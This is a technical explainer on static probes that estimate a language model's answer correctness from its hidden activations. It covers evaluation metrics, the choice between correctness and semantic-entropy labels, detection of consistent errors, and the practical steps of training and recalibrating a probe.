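# Reading a language model's uncertainty from its hidden activations: static probes and borderline inputs

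## Hidden activations, probes and the measures used to judge them

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, updates those lists over many layers, and uses the final ones to choose its next words. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to use the intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes activations as its input. A static probe takes them from one fixed place in the computation, in a single pass, and leaves the model unchanged.

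Suppose a model receives the question "What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion?" (the Vedas). The question comes from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset used in much of this research. After the model has processed the whole question, but before it writes a word, a probe reads its activations and outputs 0.5. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built probes that read the activations at this point.

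A probe score of 0.5 means that the model gets about half of such questions right only if someone has checked the probe's scores against results. The score also may not reflect anything particular to this model. The model may never have learned the fact, or the question may be one that most people and most models get wrong. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict their own success and acknowledged in a footnote that the models might instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

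### What a probe reads

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position gets a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), and that vector passes up through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + update(layer n)

The vector at any depth is the starting vector plus all updates so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions but never from later ones. Many probes therefore read the last position of the prompt, because only the vector there can depend on the whole question.

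For a sense of scale, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) works with 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each at the last prompt position, one vector for every layer and one for the input. A linear probe usually takes just one of these vectors and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, and the vector w holds one weight for each entry of h. The dot product w·h multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the products, and b is a single number added to that sum. The sigmoid maps this total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives 0.88, a total of −2 gives 0.12, and a total of zero gives 0.5.

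To fit w and b, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, stores h for each, and marks whether the model answered correctly (y = 1) or not (y = 0). A standard optimiser then finds the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that is large when p is near 1 for a wrong answer or near 0 for a correct one. If h has 2,048 numbers, there are 2,049 parameters to fit.

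Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler method. They average the activations for the questions the model got right, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and use the difference between the two averages as w. They also leave out the sigmoid, so their score ranks questions but is not a probability, and a score of 0.5 has no special meaning.

A static probe reads activations at a fixed layer and position and leaves the model unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier is not static, because they retrained the whole model along with the new output that predicts success, so their results bear on static probes only indirectly. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) object to relying on a single snapshot of the activations. Two computations can reach similar vectors by different routes, one steadily and the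 other after a late reversal, and a probe that reads only the endpoint cannot distinguish them. Their probe uses measurements of the route instead.

### Judging the scores

Take eight questions, of which the model answers four correctly, and three invented probes.

| Question | Model correct? | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
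| 3 | yes | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 5 | yes | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 7 | no | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 8 | no | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. It is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Of the 16 pairs here, probe A scores the correct answer higher in nine, the same in six and lower in one, so its AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75. Probe B scores the correct answer higher in all 16, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring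 every score would not change it.

A probe is well calibrated when its scores match how often the model is right. The model correctly answers three of the four questions that Probe A scores at 0.75 and one of the four scored at 0.25, so Probe A is perfectly calibrated on this tiny set. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Scores are grouped into bins, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers, weighted by bin size. Probe B's scores all fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. They average 0.94, but the model is right only half the time, so Probe B's ECE is 0.44.

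The choice of bins can noticeably affect the measured error. Probe B's error would be 0.48 if each of its two scores had its own bin. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, so small differences between ECEs from different papers mean little.

Probe C assigns every question the model's average accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero even though it cannot identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score.

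The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and outcome, (1/n) Σ (p − y)², and it responds to ranking and calibration together. If the true chance of a correct answer is q and the probe outputs p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The probe's output doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero only when p = q, so the probe scores best on average when it outputs the true chance. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this measure to set a floor for multiple-choice tests. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence should expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

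Because of that second term, a Brier score is also hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. If a model fails nearly every question, a probe that always outputs a number near zero will get an excellent score. The sensible comparison is with a constant probe like Probe C, which never scores worse than 0.25 if its output matches the model's average accuracy.

Probe B ranks the questions perfectly but still does worse than that constant. Its fault is easier to repair, because mapping 0.96 to 1 and 0.92 to 0 would make its scores perfect, whereas no remapping can fix Probe C. Finding the right mapping requires labelled questions like those the probe will be used on. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on trivia and applied it to mathematics problems. The ranking carried over, but the probability scale did not.

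Kadavath and colleagues' results show the same split. After training on TriviaQA alone, their classifier ranked arithmetic questions better than it ranked trivia (AUROC 0.928 against 0.864), but the probabilities it gave for arithmetic were less accurate (Brier score 0.194 against 0.151). Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data raised the already high arithmetic AUROC to 0.987 and lowered the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042.

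Which of two probes scores better can depend on the measure. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a small neural-network probe had the lower ECE, but a linear probe had the lower Brier score (0.198 against 0.202), a difference too small to justify preferring either probe.

### What the uncertainty is about

Calibration settles what 0.5 means: among questions with that score, the model gets half right. It does not settle why.

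Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each option both when guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails and when guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and a dictionary would resolve it (the word means head). Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it remains however much one knows. For a language model, aleatoric uncertainty includes uncertainty about questions so ambiguous that several answers would be right.

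Kadavath and colleagues give a clear example of epistemic uncertainty in a language model. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", their classifier estimated an 18% chance of a correct answer. When they placed an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%.

Input difficulty, by contrast, is how hard a question is for answerers in general. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used difficulty ratings for about 4,000 competition mathematics problems, based on how secondary-school students performed. A problem that most students miss is difficult in this sense even if a particular model solves it every time. They also measured each model's success rate on each problem, which is the share of its sampled answers that were correct.

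Linear probes trained on the same activations predicted difficulty for students (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87) better than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). This weakens the case for treating a probe score as self-knowledge. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did, so the activations do seem to hold information specific to the model.

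### Where probes came from and why people want them

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to recover grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed linear probes for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings throughout a network without affecting it. In one of these networks, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block measured.

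Probes for knowledge and truth followed in 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using labels. They relied on the fact that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one. Their method averaged 71.2% accuracy across the models they tested, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on labeled statements, using a small neural network rather than a linear probe. It sorted true from false statements with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model.

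Critics soon found that some of these classifiers failed on sentences containing "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) addressed the concern that a probe may detect something that only correlates with truth in its training data. They built cleaner sets of statements, including negated ones, and still found linear structure that transferred between topics, more so in larger models. In all of this work, as Belinkov had cautioned earlier, a probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it.

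Much of the appeal of probes is that they need little computation. By the time a model is ready to answer, it has already produced the activations, and a linear probe adds one dot product. The main alternative, sampling many answers and checking whether they agree, takes tens of extra generations per question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained each probe in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and found that as few as 160 labelled questions gave robust results. Running the models to collect answers and activations took much longer, roughly 160 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

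A probe also does not rely on the confidence the model states. Xi and colleagues asked a reasoning model which UK city was the first European City of Culture. The model answered York, with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100, but the right answer is Glasgow. Their probe, which reads the activations after the reasoning and just before the answer, gave 0.665. That is still too high for a wrong answer, but about a third of the answers that a calibrated probe scores at 0.665 should be wrong. Over 1,000 TriviaQA questions with ten samples each, the calibration error was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for the stated confidence. On a harder set of search-style questions, the probe had a Brier score of 0.177, while the stated confidence scored 0.416, far worse than a well-chosen constant would.

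The probe also gives a better ranking than stated confidence, at least on trivia. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the probe had an AUROC of 0.826. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.580, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Researchers disagree about how much extra knowledge this uncovers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes "Mostly Not", even though a direction fitted on only fifty examples reached an AUROC of 0.693, beating the model's output probabilities. Xi and colleagues found that their probe mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it could not. It was much weaker at identifying the correct answer among several to the same question, with an AUROC of about 0.65. The method also requires access to the activations, which text-only services do not provide.

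## Deciding what "the model's confidence" means

A probe learns to predict whatever labels the researcher supplies. Two "confidence probes" can read the same activations and still give different results for the same question, because one was trained on whether the model's answers were correct and the other on how much they varied. Anyone who builds or judges a probe therefore first needs to know what its labels measure.

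Two invented examples show why the definition of confidence matters. In the first, someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan ten times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words. It answers Astana, which is correct, six times and Almaty four times. In the second, the model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Sydney every time, although the capital is Canberra. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Sydney mistake to illustrate how models assert misconceptions as fluently as facts.

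### Five possible labels

The simplest label is 1 if a single answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers usually grade the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at every step, because it is the same each time. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, count a question as within a model's knowledge if the greedy answer is correct. They call this a heuristic, since another way of generating text might have produced a better answer. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a second language model grades the trivia answers, while multiple-choice and yes/no answers are only compared with the reference.

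The success rate is the share of K sampled answers that are correct, so it is 0.6 for Kazakhstan and 0 for Australia. It separates a question the model gets right six times in ten from one it always gets right, though ten samples give only a rough estimate. For many questions this extra detail makes no difference, because the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Only 308 questions (15.4%) had between one and nine correct answers.

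Semantic entropy needs no answer key. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample several answers and group those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model checks. In the simplest version, p_k is the share of samples in group k, and

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

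For Kazakhstan this gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). For Australia it gives 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model had answered Almaty six times and Astana four times, the entropy would still be 0.67, but the success rate would fall to 0.4.

The grouping step can mistakenly separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

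Output confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometric mean of those probabilities over the answer, so long answers don't score low just because they are long. Wording still affects the measure. For example, if the model is equally likely to begin with "Astana" or "The capital is", the first token of either answer gets a lower probability, even though both answers mean the same thing.

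The last candidate is self-judgement. Kadavath and colleagues show the model a question with one of its own answers, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of "true", which they call P(True). Chen and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately before it has written anything, and use the probability of "yes". With Phi-3.8B, the smallest of their three models, that probability had an AUROC of 0.649 on TriviaQA and 0.533 on school mathematics, so the raw signal can be weak.

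The table sets the five side by side. The values for output confidence and self-judgement are invented, like the answers themselves.

| Label | Kazakhstan: 6 right, 4 sharing one wrong answer | Australia: 10 sharing one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the greedy answer | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.6 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.67 nats | 0 nats |
| Output confidence | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Self-judgement | 0.7 | 0.95 |

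For the Australia question, correctness and success rate are at their minimum, while the other three labels all indicate near-total confidence. A model can therefore be confident even when its chance of success is low. A correctness probe that scores this question near 0 predicts well, but it would be odd to report that the model is "unsure".

### What 0.5 means under each label

An output of 0.5 from a calibrated correctness probe means maximum uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. The unavoidable part of the Brier score, q(1 − q), where q is the probe's output, reaches its maximum of 0.25 there. This uncertainty is in the probe's prediction rather than the answer itself, since a greedy answer is either right or wrong.

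A predicted success rate of 0.5 can mean two things. The model may get each such question right on about half its attempts, or it may always get half of the questions right and always get the other half wrong. The Gemma counts suggest a mixture of the two, often with a large share of the second.

With semantic entropy, 0.5 means something different again, because these probes are trained on a yes/no label. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels each question's entropy "high" or "low", using the cutoff that minimises the total squared distance between each question's entropy and the average of its group. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.67, 1.6 and 1.8. A cutoff between 0.67 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.32, while one just below 0.67 gives 0.73, so the first is better. Kazakhstan then gets the label "low", the same as Australia.

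A score of 0.5 from such a probe indicates uncertainty about which side of the cutoff a question falls on, not an even chance that the model's answer is correct. If the cutoff is 1.1 nats, a question whose ten sampled answers split four, three and three has an entropy of 1.09, just below it. The model's success rate on that question could be 0.4, 0.3 or 0, depending on which answer, if any, is right.

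Kossen and colleagues also found that, for long answers, dropping training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy helped a little, though this was unnecessary with the newer Llama-3-70B. A probe trained this way has no training examples from the middle of the range, so its intermediate scores are interpolated between clear cases.

An output confidence of 0.5 may reflect two rival answers or two phrasings of one answer. Kadavath and colleagues report that P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, is close to 50% for typical answers when the prompt contains no worked examples. In that setting, 0.5 may reflect the prompt more than the question. Worked examples improved calibration, and showing the model several of its own samples before it judged one of them helped further on short answers.

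### Two founding designs

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know", in 2022. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1, meaning that the model drew tokens from its own probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. If 20 answers were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with "I don't know". When a share s of the copies say "I know", the average loss is

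−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)],

which is smallest at p = s. The classifier therefore learns to output the success rate, here 0.67, even though every single label is a 0 or a 1.

To compute AUROC, they had to split the questions into two classes again, and they counted a question as known if its success rate exceeded 0.5. A question answered correctly 16 times out of 30 thus counts the same as one answered correctly all 30 times. With this split, the largest classifier (52 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia.

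The same classifier did much worse on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. When trained on trivia alone, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. It gave nearly every passage a low confidence score. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data improved the AUROC to 0.853 and the Brier score to 0.108. It also raised the AUROC on school mathematics problems, which were in neither training set, from 0.624 to 0.752.

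The meaning of P(IK) has since changed. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model and took the reading at the end of the question. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses the name for a single linear layer that reads activations after the answer, and adds a variant that reads them straight after the question. P(IK) results from different years may therefore not be comparable.

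Capable models now answer the questions in many public datasets almost perfectly, which leaves too few errors for training a probe on correctness labels. Hager and colleagues addressed this newer problem by slightly damaging a copy of the model, either adding random noise to its attention layers or training it to forget some material. They trained the probe on the copy and then applied it to the original. On hard questions, this probe was better calibrated than probes trained without this step.

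The other founding design is the semantic entropy probe, from 2024. Kossen and colleagues generated one greedy answer per question and stored the activations, then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They then trained a logistic regression, the linear probe of the previous section, to predict from the stored activations whether the entropy was high or low. Once trained, the probe can make this prediction without sampling more answers. Across four question datasets and models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs between roughly 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well with activations from the last token of the question as with those from the end of the answer.

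To test whether the probe tracked entropy or an incidental feature of the training questions, the same researchers placed a passage containing the answer before each question. Average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores also fell, although its training data contained no such passages. On BioASQ, however, a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions, the probe reached very high AUROCs even on early layers of one model. Kossen and colleagues think it was probably just recognising yes/no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy.

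Later papers mostly use semantic entropy probes as a baseline. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) adapted them to find unsupported statements in hospital discharge summaries and got AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.72, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 for their own classifiers. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage because the summaries already existed, so the entropy came from ten explanations of each sentence instead of ten answers to a question. Xiao and colleagues stress that uncertainty differs from factual error, but they train their classifiers on experts' marks of unsupported passages, which are close to correctness labels.

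*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) keeps the design but replaces the label with a form of self-judgement. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, turns the groups into a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" added, and takes the probability the model assigns to the option being scored. For one 32-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.890 without the extra samples. A probe trained to predict the score, which requires no answer key, did about as well as a correctness probe on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data.

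### The disagreement over the right target

Correctness labels require an answer key, which costs money and makes a label that is supposed to describe the model depend on facts about the world. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. With a key from 2020, the six answers of Astana would be marked wrong, and the success rate would drop from 0.6 to 0 without any change in the model. Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy is the more natural target because it is a property of the model itself. They also show that probes predict entropy from activations more accurately than they predict correctness. This is evidence that the activations carry information about entropy, but a label that is easy to predict can still be a poor guide to errors.

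Kossen and colleagues' more practical argument is that entropy probes work better on new kinds of questions. When they used both types of probe to detect wrong answers on datasets used in training, the average difference ranged from 2.0 AUROC points in favour of correctness probes to 2.8 in favour of entropy probes, depending on the model. On datasets absent from training, entropy probes led by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They suggest that correctness probes may rely on features specific to one dataset, such as a subject the model happens to be good at.

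Some of that lead may come from narrow training, since each probe in the comparison behind those figures was trained on a single dataset. Cho and colleagues found that correctness probes trained this way transfer badly (AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66), but that training on several datasets together gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues also improved results on school mathematics by making the training more varied. Broader training may not close the gap completely, since Kossen and colleagues also report an advantage for entropy with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B when the probes were trained on every dataset except the test one.

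The main objection to entropy is that it misses errors a model makes consistently, as in the Australia question. Farquhar and colleagues say their method, semantic entropy, does not cover such errors, which can come from common misconceptions in the training data. It is meant to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Semantic entropy still predicted errors best overall in their tests, with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a correctness probe. They conclude that confabulations made up a large share of the tested models' errors.

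Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the wrong greedy answer. They then tested each method twice, once with only self-consistent errors to detect and once with only inconsistent ones. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
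|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Output confidence | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Correctness probe, same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors very poorly, almost by definition. These errors have an entropy of about zero, which is the most confident score possible, so correct answers can at best tie with them. Correctness probes also do worse on these errors but remain useful. Tan and colleagues also found that as models grow, inconsistent errors become much rarer, while self-consistent ones stay about as frequent or increase slightly. If that continues, entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

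Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, seems to make the problem worse. Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction tuning on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with an output confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common (from 50 to 1,768 in one model). When the researchers sampled these questions again, the models repeated 68.4% of their wrong answers exactly. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in the raw models to 0.51 in the tuned ones.

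That last figure is hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' 0.790, which also came from tuned models. Sampling temperature may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues drew their repeated samples at 0.7, which makes answers more alike than the temperature of 1 that Kossen and colleagues used. Entropy labels depend on such settings, so a probe trained on those labels does too.

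Cho and colleagues use TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, to argue for correctness labels. Across four models, methods based on the model's output, including P(True) and semantic entropy, had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64 on this set, while correctness probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. Probes trained on entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. On three ordinary question sets, however, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on one of the models, matching their activation-based method. Their probes read activations while the model processed answers supplied by the dataset, so the results concern whether an answer is true and may not carry over to whether the model's own next answer will be right.

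Entropy can also fail in the opposite direction, by being high when the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models often write many different programs that all solve the same task, so the variety of their answers becomes a worse sign of ignorance as models improve. They measured variety in wording. Grouping answers by meaning would remove some of that variety, but not when several distinct answers are correct. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could give ten different correct answers, with the highest possible entropy and a success rate of 1. Kadavath and colleagues note that the success rate is also flawed here, because a model picking numbers at random would score about 0.75 without knowing what "composite" means.

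Agreement among samples can cause further problems as a training target. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains a small model's stated confidence, not a probe, and compares two targets that need no answer key. Before training, the calibration error was 0.093 for agreement among ten samples and 0.065 for a version of P(True). After training, the error was 0.432 with agreement as the target and 0.050 with P(True). The result comes from one model, but it shows that a modest bias in the label can become a large one in the trained score.

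Correctness or the success rate is the better label for catching wrong answers when a reliable answer key exists, the training questions are varied, and the model gets enough of them wrong. Entropy is a reasonable substitute without a key, but a low score doesn't show that the answer is true. If a correctness probe flags the Australia question, it may have detected some trace of Canberra in the model's activations, even though the model never says it. Or it may have learned that models often fail on countries whose capital is not the largest city, which is a pattern in the questions that would hold for many other models too.

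## Building a static probe and comparing it with simpler baselines

Once researchers have chosen a label, most of the work of building a probe is routine. They tend to make mistakes when splitting the questions into training and test sets and when choosing baselines to compare with the probe. The steps below assume correctness labels, but most also apply to semantic entropy probes.

### Collecting questions and grading answers

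The questions should include many that the model gets right and many that it gets wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets on which their models scored in the middle range. They excluded multiple-choice questions because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and those lucky answers add noise to the labels. A probe can work well with relatively few questions. Theirs did as well with 2,560 TriviaQA questions as with all 48,540, and in *From Signals to Transfer* the gains were modest beyond 128 to 256 labelled answers.

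The next step is to divide the questions into four parts: one to fit the probe, one to choose its layer and settings, one to recalibrate it and one to test it. All versions of a question, including repeated samples, rewordings and translations, belong in the same part. Otherwise the probe can do well on the test because versions of the test questions were used to build it.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the effect of this error. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and internet slang. Their probe predicts whether the supplied answer is right, not whether the model's own answer will be. They trained it on the textbook versions and tested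 it on the other styles. AUROC fell by an average of 0.053 when the test included restyled versions of training questions and by 0.095 when it did not.

Labeling each question by grading a single greedy answer takes the least compute. Grading several sampled answers instead gives an estimate of the model's success rate on that question. If the true success rate is s, the average of K graded samples has variance s(1 − s)/K. For s = 0.5, the variance is 0.25 with one sample and 0.025 with ten, but for s = 0 or s = 1 it is zero for any K. Extra samples therefore help only on questions that the model gets right some of the time. With a fixed amount of compute, it is probably better to label more questions and sample repeatedly only for those whose first few answers disagree.

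Grading by word overlap takes little compute, but it can mark a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it differently from the key. In *From Signals to Transfer*, probes trained on grades from a language-model judge had higher AUROCs than probes trained on word-overlap grades. The same judge supplied the study's default labels, so the comparison may favour it. Judges also make mistakes. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, compared their judge's grades with those of native speakers of six languages and found 90.3% agreement. Agreement was lowest in Japanese, where the judge tended to mark correct answers wrong.

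The prompt also affects the probe, because it changes the activations. When *From Signals to Transfer* asked two models to add a one-sentence explanation to their multiple-choice answers, the models stayed about as accurate, but the probes generally got worse. Longer reasoning recovered only part of the loss, so short, direct answers are the safer default.

### Choosing the token position and layer

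A reading at the last token of the question comes early enough for a system to decline the question or pass it to a stronger model. Waiting until the last token of the answer gives a later reading, but one that can reflect what the model wrote. Kyriakou and colleagues compared the two for Qwen3 8B on French questions. On MKQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.73 before the answer and 0.82 after it. On exam questions they converted to an open-ended format, it was 0.71 before and 0.78 after.

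The French-trained probe stayed better calibrated on another language when it read the activations before the answer rather than after it. Its calibration error on Polish MKQA questions was 0.13 before the answer and 0.24 after.

To choose a layer, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tried every second layer of the smaller models and every fourth layer of the larger ones. They used three-fold cross-validation, fitting the probe on two thirds of the questions, scoring it on the remaining third, and repeating until each third had been scored. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, so the middle layer is only a starting point for the search.

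A common error is to try every layer on the test questions and report the best one, which inflates the score. In their medical study, Mishra and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels as a check, so there was nothing to learn. The average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the best layer for each model and style averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style, and reached 0.622 in one case.

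The same error can make a probe seem to transfer better than it does. The loss of 0.095 from a change of style is calculated using the layer with the best test results for each style. When the researchers chose the layer using only textbook questions, the loss was 0.160.

Using several layers removes the need to choose, but joining all the vectors end to end multiplies the number of weights, and in *From Signals to Transfer* it did not reliably help. Kyriakou and colleagues took a weighted average of the layers instead:

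h̄ = Σ α_l h_l, where the weights α_l are positive and sum to one.

The fitting procedure learns the weights together with the probe, adding one parameter per layer. Averaging makes sense only because each layer adds to the same running sum, so a given entry of the vector keeps roughly the same meaning from layer to layer. The middle layers received the largest weights.

### Fitting, recalibrating and testing

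Before fitting, the researcher rescales each entry of the activation vector:

x_j = (h_j − m_j) / s_j,

where m_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over the training questions alone. The fit then minimises the average log loss plus a penalty, λ Σ w_j². Without the rescaling, the penalty would weigh most heavily on entries that happen to have small values, since those need large weights to have any effect. Cross-validation inside the training set can choose λ.

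The penalty is there because probes often have more weights than training examples. The medical probes had 800 examples for vectors of 2,304 to 4,096 numbers. With so many weights, a linear probe can usually separate the training examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. Without a penalty, the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew, and every score would drift towards 0 or 1.

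A small neural network adds little over a linear probe. In the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, a network with 128 hidden units gained 0.037 AUROC on average, and its confidence interval overlapped that of the linear probe in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. *From Signals to Transfer* found that networks helped with weak inputs, such as a single entropy value, but hardly at all with full activation vectors, and that they generally did worse on new datasets. Even a probe that used only the difference between the two class averages matched logistic regression overall in the medical study and did better on clinical notes, the style furthest from the training data.

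The raw scores then need recalibrating on questions kept aside for that purpose. Platt scaling replaces the score with

p′ = sigmoid(a·t + c),

where t is the probe's total before the sigmoid and a and c are two fitted numbers. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down, which is more flexible but needs more data. For the medical probes, the average calibration error was 0.341 for raw scores, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression.

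Some of that remaining 0.135 is probably noise. The final test had about 100 items per condition, or about ten per bin if spread evenly over ten bins. With so few items per bin, even a perfectly calibrated probe would show an error of about 0.1.

A probe has to be recalibrated on the kind of input it will be used on. For Llama 3 8B, the cutoff that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook questions, 0.97 for patients' questions, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. An answer scoring 0.5 would therefore be classified as wrong in the first three styles but right in slang.

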